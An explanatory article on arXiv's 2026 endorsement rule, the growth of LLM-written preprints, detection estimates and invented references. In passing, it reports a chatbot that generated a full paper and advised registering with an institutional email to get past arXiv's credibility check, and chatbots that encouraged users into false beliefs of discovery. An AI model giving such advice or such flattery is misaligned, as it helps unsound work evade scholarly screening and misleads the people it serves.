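# arXiv's 2026 endorsement rule for new authors and the surge of AI-written papers

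## How arXiv decided who could post before 2026

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is the world's largest server for preprints, research papers that authors make public before, or without, peer review. In peer review a journal asks other specialists to judge a manuscript before publishing it, and arXiv does nothing of the kind. Reading and posting are both free. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists supply most of the papers, and arXiv also takes work in statistics, economics, electrical engineering, quantitative biology and quantitative finance. Since 2004 it has required endorsement, meaning that a person needs approval before submitting a first paper in a subject area. For most academics the approval came automatically, on the strength of a university email address, until 21 January 2026, when arXiv stopped treating such an address as sufficient.

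### Origins and governance

*Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016), a sociological study of arXiv, traces the service to a 1989 email list through which 150 to 180 physicists exchanged full papers. The files soon filled the members' disks. Paul Ginsparg, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, wrote software that kept the papers on a central machine and emailed members only a daily digest, from which they could request papers. The service opened in August 1991. In *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), Ginsparg recalled expecting it to receive about a hundred articles a year and last about three months. He also wanted to make access to new results fairer. Physicists already mailed each other drafts on paper, but how early someone saw a result depended on where they worked and how prominent their institution was.

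arXiv added new subject areas at the request of researchers. In the early years, whoever proposed an area became its moderator, so a researcher in the field decided what belonged in it.

arXiv moved with Ginsparg to Cornell University in 2001. The *Archive of News and Announcements through November 2020*, arXiv's own log, dates the transfer of oversight to 4 September of that year and the transfer of the hardware to 13 December. On 1 July 2026 arXiv left Cornell and became an independent nonprofit, with the university and the Simons Foundation, a New York science charity, as its founding members and a board of eight directors. Greg Morrisett, the Cornell dean who oversaw arXiv before the separation, gave two main reasons in an interview with Jones (2026). Universities are badly set up to run software services, and some donors would rather write a check to an independent body than to Cornell.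 Morrisett put the cost of the operation at roughly $6 million a year and its staff at 27. For the previous couple of years it had run a deficit.

### What a place on arXiv is worth

Posting gives an author a public date stamp, which the fields that use arXiv accept as proof of who had a result first. Applicants for jobs and grants also list preprints as evidence of recent work. Ginsparg thought a candidate's preprints from the last couple of years were a much better guide to future output than older journal articles. He thought a grant reviewer in a field that relies on arXiv would be surprised if an applicant had posted nothing recent there. In the most extreme case, Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture only on arXiv, and it still won him the Fields Medal in 2006 and a million-dollar Millennium Prize in 2010.

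Much of this standing comes from the other papers on the server. Reyes-Galindo estimated that 70 to 80% of physics journal papers appeared on arXiv first. Ginsparg reported that more than 80% of the high-energy physics papers posted between 2007 and 2014 later came out in journals, and that most of the others were theses, lecture notes and conference papers not meant for journals. A physicist who opened an unfamiliar arXiv paper could therefore assume that it would probably pass review somewhere. Outsiders make the same assumption with less reason. Morrisett complained to Jones that journalists sometimes take an arXiv paper "as gospel" and that appearing there can carry an "imprimatur of being official".

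arXiv removes a public paper outright only in rare cases, such as a copyright violation. An author can post a corrected version or a withdrawal notice, but the earlier versions remain available with their original dates. arXiv therefore has nearly all of its control over what it hosts in the short period before a paper goes public.

### From account to announcement

In the years before the 2026 rule, a new author registered on arXiv's website with an email address and chose a category. If the author had never posted in that endorsement domain (the subject area within which one endorsement is valid), arXiv's system checked the account data and either endorsed the author automatically or asked for a personal endorsement, in which an established arXiv author vouched for the newcomer. All of condensed matter physics, including work on superconductors, formed one domain, so a single endorsement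 covered it. In the section named "physics", each subclass, such as medical physics or accelerator physics, was a separate domain. arXiv could still reject or move a paper after its author was endorsed.

Software then checks the files for missing text, missing references, mismatched author names, and any run of seven or more words that already appears in another arXiv paper. Next, a naive Bayes classifier estimates which category the paper belongs in. It ignores the few hundred most common words and compares the remaining technical terms, such as "superconductivity", with those in past papers from each category. For each category, it multiplies the probabilities of finding each term there, as if the terms occurred independently, and it picks the category with the best score. Ginsparg told Reyes-Galindo he was surprised that the papers the program could not place anywhere tended to be fringe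 science.

Another filter uses the most common English words, which the classifier discards. How often a writer uses each one varies with the writer's field and native language. The software uses these frequencies to map papers, with physics in one region and computer science in another. Papers by people without training in a field tend to fall outside the clusters, whatever their topic. Ginsparg called the result "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering". Reyes-Galindo was more cautious, noting that the filters learn partly from moderators' past decisions and that moderators see the classifier's output when they make new ones, so bias in either could reinforce bias in the other. He did not measure how large the effect was.

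Moderators, who are unpaid specialists with the highest degree in their field, then look at the paper but do not referee it. *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's own description of the job, describes a typical day as ten papers in about ten minutes. A moderator who is content with a paper does nothing. The moderators Reyes-Galindo interviewed relied on quick clues: a name they knew, a title on a current research topic, and sensible references. They read few papers in full. Their test was whether a competent journal editor would send the manuscript to referees, and their instructions were to accept it when in doubt.

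If nobody objects, a paper submitted by 2 p.m. US Eastern time normally goes out at 8 p.m. the same day. If the software or a moderator flags the paper, it is put on hold for a closer look. Papers on hold are often rejected, according to CERN Courier. If a paper isn't rejected, the moderator can release it in the category the author chose or move it to another.

Two of the categories a paper can be moved to, general physics and general mathematics, have a poor reputation. Ginsparg created general physics for authors who had credentials but whose papers interested no existing community, and Reyes-Galindo found physicists describing it as a trash bin. A transfer there can seriously harm a researcher without a secure post. The Nobel laureate Brian Josephson accused arXiv of blacklisting people. Ginsparg denied that arXiv targeted individuals, but conceded that its system flags topics physicists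 gave up on long ago. Phil Gibbs, an independent scientist, set up a rival server, viXra, which professional physicists mostly ignore.

arXiv used to reject few papers outright. Between July 2014 and June 2015, moderators rejected slightly less than 1% of physics papers, and one moderator could recall rejecting three, perhaps five, in ten years. With so few rejections, quick checks by volunteers were enough.

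Submissions to arXiv have grown faster than the number of people checking them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. When Reyes-Galindo wrote, arXiv listed 135 moderators and handled about 100,000 papers a year, or about 740 per moderator. More recently, Invest in Open Infrastructure, which keeps a directory of research services, recorded "200+" moderators. With 200 moderators, the 284,000 articles arXiv added in 2025 would come to about 1,400 each. The comparison is rough because several moderators may share a category and some categories are far busier than others. arXiv was also short of paid staff. When submissions were running at up to 1,200 a day, its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told Scientific American that it had been "understaffed and underfunded"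 for years.

### Why arXiv introduced endorsement

In its first decade, arXiv had no formal test of who could submit. *Peer review in context*, a 2002 essay, notes that this let "quacks" publish their own manuscripts along with everyone else. Several moderators, some of them anonymous, had about 24 hours to decide what to keep out. The essay found no official way to appeal their decisions. It also repeats a rumour of blacklists and reports that excluded authors had sued arXiv's operators on free speech grounds.

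arXiv announced endorsement on 17 January 2004, and the notice survives in the *Archive of News and Announcements*. Until then, arXiv explained, moderators and administrators had "worked behind the scenes" to keep the content suitable for its readers. The growing number of submissions now made an automated system necessary. Members of each scientific community would endorse newcomers, which would keep papers relevant to current research and hold down costs, so that access could stay free. arXiv phased the system in. At first only a small fraction of new submitters would have to provide an endorsement, and later most would, while people already active in a topic might be exempt.

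In the notice, arXiv gave relevance and cost as its reasons for endorsement. Endorsement was a check on people, and arXiv did not present it as a check on whether a particular paper was correct or even good. It also moved some of the work from a small staff to the much larger group of existing authors.

Most academics never had to find an endorser because arXiv endorsed them automatically, based on subject, previous submissions and academic affiliation. Authors from known universities and research institutes usually qualified, and arXiv encouraged submitters to add an institutional email to their accounts for this purpose. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that by January 2026 a first-time submitter needed only an email address from a reputable institution. Personal endorsement was still required for independent researchers, people at companies or institutes that arXiv did not recognise,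 and anyone else whose account data did not qualify them for automatic endorsement. arXiv's rules required one endorser per domain, although Reyes-Galindo gives the number as two.

The shortcut won because software can read the domain of an email address at once, whereas a personal endorsement takes up the time of two people, one of whom gains nothing from it. The address also showed that a university had already admitted or hired its owner. Ginsparg applied this reasoning to a disputed paper from a researcher at a respected institution, telling Reyes-Galindo that he would have great difficulty demoting such a paper because its author had "already passed through so many levels of filtering". arXiv extended the same trust after endorsement, giving papers from accredited institutions much lighter scrutiny than others, or none.

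arXiv knew that the shortcut let some bad papers in. Ginsparg thought that some pseudo-science had probably reached the site because its authors had institutional posts and otherwise conventional records, and he did not consider this a problem at the time. An institutional email also covers many people who are not researchers. Morrisett told Jones that arXiv often receives students' homework, and that the authors of unsound proofs on famous problems sometimes have a university affiliation. Singh (2025), who studies how AI is changing scientific work, adds alumni accounts, hospital affiliations and departmental mailing lists to the ways in which someone outside a research community can hold the right kind of address.

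### "Career review"

Ginsparg calls this way of filtering "career review", as opposed to peer review. It is based on whether an author has had the kind of education and company that usually produces a competent argument, rather than on an examination of the argument itself. He used the phrase in a conversation with Singh in the autumn of 2025, but he had described the same idea to Reyes-Galindo a decade earlier. He explained then that the community consists of "our friends and the friends of our friends", meaning the people whom arXiv's scientists know and respect, judged by training, background and publication record, and the people they refer.

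Endorsement is the clearest example, but the later stages relied on the same evidence. A moderator who recognised a name was judging the author's career, and the filter did this indirectly by detecting how physicists use common words. Ginsparg calls the moderator's quick look "the one look approximation to peer review". A paper claiming that Einstein is wrong failed at that stage if the author showed no knowledge of why the claim is so improbable or of the work that had already dealt with it. A surprising claim could pass if the author had clearly read the field's literature.

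The method's weakness is that it doesn't test a paper's argument. It works only if the outward signs of training are hard to acquire without the training, as they were for most of arXiv's history, when learning to write like a physicist took years among physicists. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that write text, removed much of that difficulty. In the papers that worried Ginsparg in 2025, the abstract and even single paragraphs looked reasonable, and the faults appeared only when a reader tried to follow the logic from one step to the next, which a moderator with a minute for each paper cannot do. Ginsparg told Singh that good prose might even have become a bad sign.

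The email check was just as easy to learn. On a hike in the Adirondacks, Ginsparg's son asked an LLM on his phone how to publicize a new theory of the universe. It produced an abstract, then a complete paper with figures and references, then instructions for submitting to arXiv. When he asked whether a lack of expertise would be a problem, its answer was to register with an institutional email, because arXiv treats affiliation as a mark of credibility. The exchange took less than five minutes. This one anecdote cannot show how many people followed such advice, but the advice was accurate. On 30 October 2025, less than three months before arXiv changed its rule, Singh called for a discussion of sending every first-time submission through a human endorser who could vouch for the paper's reasoning.

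## How much of the surge up to January 2026 was written by AI

Nobody has measured directly how much of arXiv's growth came from AI-written papers. LLMs are estimated to have written or heavily reworked roughly a fifth of the computer science abstracts posted in 2025, and a much smaller share in mathematics. These estimates don't measure how much of the surge AI caused, since a researcher who has a chatbot tidy an abstract may post no more papers than before. They also don't measure the share of bad papers. Discussions of arXiv's rule often treat more papers, more AI text and more bad papers as one trend, although the evidence for each comes from different data.

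### Submissions and rejections before the rule

arXiv received 26,000 submissions in September 2025, a record at the time, according to Singh. The count for September 2024 was 20,569, so the rise over the year was 26%. Between the Septembers of 2016 and 2024, Boboris's figures work out to growth of about 9.6% a year. At that pace September 2025 would have brought some 22,500 submissions, about 3,500 fewer than arXiv received. This is only a rough measure of the acceleration. Single months vary, the baseline already includes nearly two years in which authors had ChatGPT, and research on AI was growing fast whether or not AI wrote the papers.

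The monthly count also seems to leave out manuscripts that moderators reject. *Monthly Submissions*, arXiv's statistics page, gave a running total of 2,980,812 submissions on 12 March 2026. That total plus the 2,431 articles that arXiv took over from elsewhere exactly equals the number of articles available to readers. If the 26,000 comes from the same count, moderators handled more than that.

The rejection rate also climbed sharply from 2023, after years in which it had been low and stable, according to a graph that Ginsparg shared with Singh. The graph ends in September 2025, a month before arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025), so that change cannot explain the climb. But moderators may have become stricter as they grew suspicious of AI-written text, so the higher rejection rate does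 not by itself prove that papers got worse.

Rejecting a paper usually takes longer than accepting one, because someone has to look at a doubtful paper again. The fluent but empty papers that worried Ginsparg are especially slow to catch, because they make large claims in the abstract and introduction that the conclusion often doesn't address.

### How researchers estimate AI-written text

One method relies on word frequencies. LLMs use some words far more often than people do. Researchers take abstracts from before ChatGPT as a sample of human writing, have an LLM rewrite them, and compare how often each word occurs in the two versions. They then treat a newer collection of papers as a mixture of both. If a share α of the collection comes from an LLM, the expected frequency of each word is

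(1 − α) × its frequency in human text + α × its frequency in LLM text.

The estimator picks the value of α that makes the observed words most likely. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of human-written abstracts, 11% of LLM-written ones, and 3% of this year's. Then α is 20%, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. The real calculation does this for many words at once.

The result is a share for the whole collection and does not identify which papers an LLM wrote. It also misses authors who edit out the typical words. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) uses a related method, looking for words whose frequency jumped after ChatGPT appeared, and presents its figures as lower bounds for this reason. Its highest figures, for some groups of papers, were around 30%, and the study suggests that true use may be close to that elsewhere too. Native English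 speakers, for example, may use LLMs as often as other authors but be better at noticing and deleting unnatural words.

The other method is a trained detector, which learns from labelled examples of human and machine text and then classifies each document. Pangram, a commercial detector, has a published error rate below 1%. But if arXiv used such a tool to reject papers and received 26,000 human-written ones a month, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean 260 wrongly rejected each month. Other detectors do worse. Yu, Luo and Madasu (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, tested 18 of them on a collection of 788,984 AI-written peer reviews and matching human ones, and found it difficult to identify AI text in a single review.

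Neither method can distinguish a paper polished by AI from one generated by it. A chemist with sound results who asks a chatbot to correct the English may end up with the same vocabulary as someone who asks it for an entire paper. This difference matters more to arXiv than the presence of AI text. Ginsparg told Singh that he was not trying to build a blunt AI detector, and that it was harmless for non-native speakers to clean up their prose with AI. His prototypes check for other signs, such as the density of the text, a structure like bullet-point slides, and traces of machine translation that suggest someone has pasted in whole paragraphs. He intended them to flag papers for human review.

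### AI text in arXiv papers

The most detailed estimate for arXiv comes from Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*. They tested arXiv's claim that LLMs were producing many of the review articles in computer science, which was its reason for restricting them. From arXiv's public dataset they sampled up to 500 papers a month in each of four fields from 2020 to 2025, for a total of 124,461. They used a language model, Gemma 2, to separate reviews (including surveys and position papers) from other papers based only on titles and abstracts. On 140 papers the researchers had labelled by hand, it scored 92% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed reviews and papers wrongly labelled as reviews.

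Elazar and Antoniak then applied both kinds of detector to the titles and abstracts. They ran the word-frequency estimator on the whole sample and Pangram on 100 papers a month per field, to save money. As a check, they tried both on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, before LLM writing was common. Pangram flagged none. The word-frequency estimator attributed 13.1% of the reviews and 1.9% of the other papers to LLMs, so they corrected its later results with the formula

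corrected share = (raw share − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate).

Correcting for false positives lowers the share for 2025 reviews from about 37.6% to 28.2%, calculated as (37.6 − 13.1) ÷ (100 − 13.1). This assumes that the estimator misses no AI text and that its false-positive rate did not change after 2022.

With this correction, the AI share rose from 12.9% in 2023 to 28.2% in 2025 for computer science reviews, and from 6.2% to 18.9% for other computer science papers. Pangram's estimates rose more steeply, from 7.4% to 43.3% for reviews and from 2.7% to 23.3% for other papers. The Pangram shares for 2025 are lower when calculated from the paper counts in the same study, at about 39% and 19%. Pangram's figure for reviews is also uncertain because reviews made up only about 8% of computer science papers, so a sample of 1,200 papers for the year would contain about 95 of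 them.

Reviews had a higher rate of AI text than other papers but accounted for less of it overall, because there were far fewer of them. Elazar and Antoniak counted 12,133 computer science reviews and 141,775 other papers in 2025. Scaling up Pangram's results, they estimated that LLMs had generated 4,783 of the reviews and 26,801 of the other papers. By that estimate, a complete ban on reviews would not have affected about 85% of the LLM-generated papers.

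Adding reviews and other papers together gives these totals for 2025:

| Field | Papers | AI text, word frequencies | AI text, Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 153,908 | 30,156 (19.6%) | 31,584 (20.5%) |
| Physics | 26,904 | 3,108 (11.6%) | 2,756 (10.2%) |
| Statistics | 5,926 | 583 (9.8%) | 687 (11.6%) |
| Mathematics | 58,181 | 397 (0.7%) | 1,749 (3.0%) |

The two methods give nearly the same number of AI-attributed computer science papers for 2025, but for 2024 the word-frequency estimator gives 18,358 and Pangram only 6,785. One possible explanation is that light editing shifts word frequencies without making a whole abstract look machine-written. From 2024 to 2025, the number of AI-attributed papers rose by about 12,000 according to the word-frequency estimator and about 25,000 according to Pangram. Those rises equal about a quarter and a half of the total increase in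 computer science papers, which was about 50,000 by Elazar and Antoniak's totals. Neither fraction measures how much of the growth AI caused, because some of those authors would have written their papers anyway.

Mathematics grew with very little detectable AI text. The study's totals rise from 43,033 papers in 2024 to 58,181 in 2025, an increase about nine times the number Pangram flagged in all of 2025. The totals probably overstate the growth, because they rise by 43% across all four fields, much faster than arXiv's submissions grew between the two Septembers. An author may also have used an LLM to find a proof but written the abstract without it. Still, the mathematics figures are a reason not to assume that every extra paper was written by AI.

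Elazar and Antoniak also checked whether an AI-written abstract meant an AI-written paper. They obtained the full text of 430 of the 437 computer science papers from 2023 to 2025 whose abstracts Pangram had flagged, and Pangram classified 57.9% of those texts as AI-generated. Apparently many authors used an LLM for the abstract and wrote most of the paper themselves. If the same proportions held for all the flagged papers of 2025, about 18,000 computer science papers, or 12% of the total, would have had AI-generated text throughout.

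These figures cover only papers that arXiv posted. Elazar and Antoniak asked for data on rejected submissions but did not get it, so they expect their rates to be lower than those among all submissions.

### Whether authors who use LLMs post more papers

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared authors' output before and after they started using an LLM. The study, which Ginsparg co-wrote, appeared in *Science* a month before arXiv changed its rule. It covered 1.2 million preprints from arXiv, 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology) and 676,000 from SSRN (social science, law and the humanities), dated January 2018 to June 2024. An author counted as an LLM user from the first paper whose abstract crossed a threshold on a word-frequency detector. The researchers compared the change in that author's monthly output with the change among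 similar authors who had not crossed the threshold. They left out the core AI fields because their rapid growth would have distorted the result.

Output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. On arXiv the increase was 43.0% for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia and 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This pattern fits the idea that LLMs save the most time for people writing in a second language. Some of the extra papers may therefore be ordinary research that its authors could now write up faster.

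Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that LLMs caused the increase. An author can cross the threshold only by posting a paper, so the apparent date of adoption is more likely to fall in a productive period. Early adopters may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. Even if LLMs caused the whole increase, it would account for only part of the surge. If, for illustration, a fifth of authors took up LLMs and each posted 36% more papers, total output would rise by about 7%. The models of 2025 were better than those in the study, though.

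The researchers also tested whether good writing still indicated good work. They measured the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words, and used later publication in a journal or at a conference as a stand-in for quality. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference.

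Among LLM-assisted papers, complex writing goes with poorer publication outcomes. This supports Ginsparg's suspicion that polished prose could have become a bad sign, but it does not show that LLM-assisted papers are worse on average. Publication is also slow, and the researchers counted only papers posted from the start of 2023 to June 2024, so many sound manuscripts would still have been with referees when the count ended. Either way, moderators can no longer use the quality of the English to decide which papers to read closely.

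### References to papers that do not exist

Hallucinated references, which are citations an LLM invents to works that do not exist, come closer to measuring bad papers. Polishing sentences with an LLM shouldn't introduce them, but asking it for sources and not checking them can. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that 13 LLMs hallucinated between 14% and 95% of the citations they produced in a test, depending on the model. Recent publications were the worst affected. An LLM can also cite a real paper with the wrong authors, year or journal, which *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats separately from inventing a citation.

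*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Ginsparg was again a co-author. The study came out in May 2026, but its data end in August 2025, before the rule.

The researchers extracted the title of each reference, searched for it in two large databases of scholarly work, and found 95.1% of the references. They then used an LLM to set aside items that were not academic references, fixed badly extracted titles, and searched again. They looked in Google Scholar for the 1.54% that remained unmatched and kept only the ones they still could not verify.

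Some real references fail such a search because of formatting errors or because the databases do not cover the source. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers used that earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. Their method estimates how many references LLMs invented, but it does not establish that any particular one is fake.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, compared with 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. arXiv had an estimated 3,353 invented references that month, about a quarter of the total across the four collections, while PubMed Central had almost two thirds. Assuming that the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were 146,932 invented references across all four collections in 2025.

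The invented references were spread thinly over many papers. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points over the study period, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. This looks more like authors adding a few unchecked suggestions to their reference lists than like many wholly fabricated manuscripts. There could still have been many such manuscripts, because an LLM that can search the web may generate an entire paper in which most of the references are real.

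arXiv's moderators caught some of these papers. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected, a kind of data Elazar and Antoniak had lacked. In August 2025 the hallucination rate in rejected manuscripts was 2.2%, or 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they were probably rejecting these papers for other faults that tend to accompany invented references. The researchers estimated that 78.8% of the invented references still got through.

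These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many papers arXiv was rejecting. If rejected papers contained 21.2% of the invented references, at 4.5 times the usual rate, they must have contained about 5.6% of all references. That implies a rejection rate of about 6% if their reference lists were as long as those of accepted papers, or nearly 11% if they were half as long. At 26,000 papers a month, that is roughly 1,500 to 3,000 rejections. Only the order of magnitude is reliable, because the calculation combines a ratio from a single month with a pass rate that may cover a longer period. The estimated rate is far above the rate for physics papers a decade earlier, which was just under 1%. Applied to the 9,869 submissions of September 2016, that earlier rate would have meant about 100 rejections.

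A more widely quoted figure, one paper in 277, comes from an audit of biomedical papers, though some websites have wrongly applied it to arXiv. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported the audit in a letter to *The Lancet*. The figure is the share of papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 with at least one invented reference, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The rate was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. The Next Web, a technology news site, quoted the figures in an article about arXiv's penalties but correctly described the papers as biomedical.

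The audit found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 papers published since January 2023, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimated twice that number for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The difference comes largely from their methods. Topaz's team left out references without PubMed identifiers and, as Practical Neurology noted, did not test how many fakes its procedure missed. Zhao and colleagues counted the whole statistical excess of titles they could not find. In both studies, the steepest rise started in mid-2024.

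Invented references also get through peer review. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. An invented reference is therefore a sign of carelessness, but on its own it is weak evidence that the author is an outsider or that the research is worthless.

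### New submitters and established authors

Endorsement applies to people posting for the first time in a subject area, so its usefulness depends on who was sending the bad papers. Ginsparg told Singh that the surge came mainly from new submitters and that long-time contributors were not "going to the dark side". Some newcomers were sincere, but a chatbot had encouraged them too much. Ginsparg mentioned a man who spent three weeks convinced he had discovered a new branch of mathematics. Others were padding their CVs with surveys that had no content, or citing one another in loops to inflate their citation counts. Singh reports this as Ginsparg's reading of arXiv's data and gives no breakdown by type of author. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that AI generated a large fraction of the fraudulent submissions, but that doesn't establish how many there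 were.

Zhao and colleagues provide the best independent support. They counted how many papers the last-named author of each arXiv preprint had published by the end of 2022. Those whose preprints contained invented references had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than last-named authors on comparable papers, and were more likely to have none. Invented references were also more common in papers by single authors and small teams. Elazar and Antoniak found a smaller difference in AI-written abstracts, which Pangram flagged for 11% of junior authors and 7% of senior ones. They advised caution about that result because nine of the 20 author profiles they checked by hand were wrong.

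Other evidence points to people who already post often. The thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025) includes a word-frequency study of 1.1 million papers up to September 2024, which found more AI-modified text among papers whose first authors posted preprints more often. The increase in output that Kusumegi and colleagues found was likewise among authors who had papers both before and after they started using an LLM. In October 2026, Boboris described a sharp rise in submissions per author.

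These findings can all be true, because someone who was new in 2023 could be a frequent author by 2025. Zhao and colleagues found that the arXiv output of authors who cited invented references nearly doubled relative to that of comparable authors from the years before 2023 to 2025, closing the gap in productivity. Those who had already posted in a subject area by January 2026 did not need endorsement there.

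## The January 2026 rule: why it came and how it works

Before January 2026, most first-time submitters got their endorsement by showing that they had access to an email account at a university or research institute. arXiv's written policy was stricter. *Author Registration*, the help page for new users, required any claimed affiliation to be current and listed physical presence, funding and an email address as the usual signs of one. arXiv could permanently suspend anyone who misrepresented an affiliation. But the registration procedure checked much less. New users chose a username and password, then entered their name, institution and the archives (arXiv's main subject sections) they were most likely to submit to. arXiv then verified their email address, which showed that they controlled the account but not that they did research at the institution or knew anything about the subject of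 their paper.

### Why the email check failed

A graduate who left twenty years ago and kept an alumni account could pass the mailbox check, although claiming the university as a current affiliation would break the policy. Hospital staff and first-year undergraduates could pass without breaking it, because their affiliation is real, but that affiliation doesn't show whether they are trained in, for example, cosmology. arXiv could have refused addresses from separate alumni domains, but this would have solved only part of the problem, because at many universities a student's address looks the same as a professor's.

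The gap had existed since the endorsement system began, but for years it did little harm. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, suggests this was because the early users were professional researchers, so arXiv "ran on reputational risk". They posted a paper only when they thought it was ready, because colleagues would notice and remember if it was wrong. An institutional email worked as a check because most people who had one and wanted to post on arXiv also had a reputation in the field to protect. It doesn't work for someone with a hospital address who submits a new theory of gravity, because they have no reputation among physicists to lose.

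LLMs made it easier for people in that position to reach arXiv. On Ginsparg's hike, his son asked how people outside the research community even know about arXiv, and the chatbot exchange that followed ended with the advice to use an institutional email. Singh wrote that this advice turned "an informal heuristic into an instruction manual". It helped only people who already had a university address and did not know that it was enough.

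Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much information such a check can lose even when the check itself stays the same. For a first submission that comes with an institutional email, the chance that the paper is sound is

(share of papers that are sound × share of sound papers with the address) ÷ (share of all papers with the address).

The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that 10% of first submissions are unsound, and that 90% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones come with an institutional email. Later, half of first submissions are unsound and 60% of those have the address, while the figure for sound papers stays at 90%. For every 1,000 first submissions, this gives:

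| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sound papers with the address | 810 of 900 | 450 of 500 |
| Unsound papers with the address | 20 of 100 | 300 of 500 |
| All papers with the address | 830 | 750 |
| Chance that a paper with the address is sound | 98% | 60% |

A sound paper is 4.5 times as likely as an unsound one to come with the address in the earlier period, but only 1.5 times as likely in the later period. The growing share of unsound papers lowers the chance that a paper with the address is sound more than the spread of addresses among their authors does. If half of the papers were unsound but still only 20% of those had the address, that chance would be 82%. If unsound papers stayed at 10% and 60% of them had the address, it would be 93%.

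An estimate that the unsound share of first submissions would rise to 50% may well be too high. The data on rejected manuscripts from Zhao and colleagues imply that arXiv was turning away very roughly 6 to 11% of all submissions in August 2025, although the rate among first submissions could have been much higher. If the unsound share rose to only 20%, and 60% of the unsound papers carried the address, the chance that a paper with the address is sound would fall to 86%. The number of unsound papers passing the check would still grow from 20 to 120 per 1,000 first submissions, and moderators would have to catch them.

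### From mathematics to the whole of arXiv

arXiv changed the check in one field first. In December 2025 it stopped endorsing new mathematics authors on the strength of an institutional email alone. On 21 January 2026 it extended the change to every subject.

Singh had recommended more friction in categories with especially high volume, which would suggest computer science. The day after Singh's article appeared, arXiv restricted review articles and position papers in computer science. But it began the endorsement change in mathematics, where Elazar and Antoniak found less AI text than in any of the other three fields they sampled.

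The choice may partly reflect the kind of bad papers that mathematics attracts, including the unsound proofs of famous problems that Morrisett had complained about. A single wrong step can ruin a long proof, and a moderator who looks at a paper for a minute is unlikely to find it, so information about the author is especially useful in this field.

The trial lasted less than two months, including the winter holidays. That was enough time to test whether the procedure worked in practice, but not to learn much about its effect on the papers.

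Wijers, the chair of arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the January extension was an attempt to curb a growing number of fraudulent submissions. *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's instructions for mathematics authors, describes the purpose more broadly, presenting endorsement as a fair, sustainable and scalable way to verify that contributors "belong to the scientific community". arXiv had explained the older, email-based system in almost the same words, so it changed only the evidence it would accept, not the purpose of endorsement.

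The rule fits this broader purpose better than it fits Wijers's explanation. It tests whether a newcomer has some connection to people who already publish on arXiv. Fraud depends on what an author did, which endorsement doesn't examine. A student who wrote every word of a first paper needs endorsement, and so does a newcomer who had a chatbot produce one, but an established author who has a chatbot produce a paper in their usual field doesn't.

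Such a connection can also matter for papers that contain no errors. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that AI will lead to many papers that are correct but nobody cares about. Checking for mistakes would not filter out those papers, but an endorser from the field might notice that a paper has nothing to do with current work there.

### The two routes to endorsement

Only the person who submits a paper needs endorsement, not co-authors who leave the submission to a colleague. Since 21 January 2026 there have been two routes:

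- **Automatic endorsement** requires both an institutional email and earlier authorship of an arXiv paper in the same domain.
- **Personal endorsement**, by an established author in the domain, is for everyone else.

To qualify for automatic endorsement, an author must be named on an earlier paper and have claimed it, which means registering it as their own in their arXiv account. *Math Endorsement* specifies a claimed paper that a co-author submitted. This is the usual case, since anyone who had submitted the paper themselves would normally already have an endorsement.

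| Author's position in the domain | Before the change | Since the change |
|---|---|---|
| Has already submitted a paper there | No new endorsement needed | No new endorsement needed |
| Institutional email and a claimed paper | Automatic | Automatic |
| Institutional email, no claimed paper | Usually automatic | Personal |
| Claimed paper, no institutional email | Sometimes automatic | Personal |
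| Neither | Personal | Personal |

The main change is in the third row. An institutional email used to be enough for most people in that position, but now they need someone to vouch for them.

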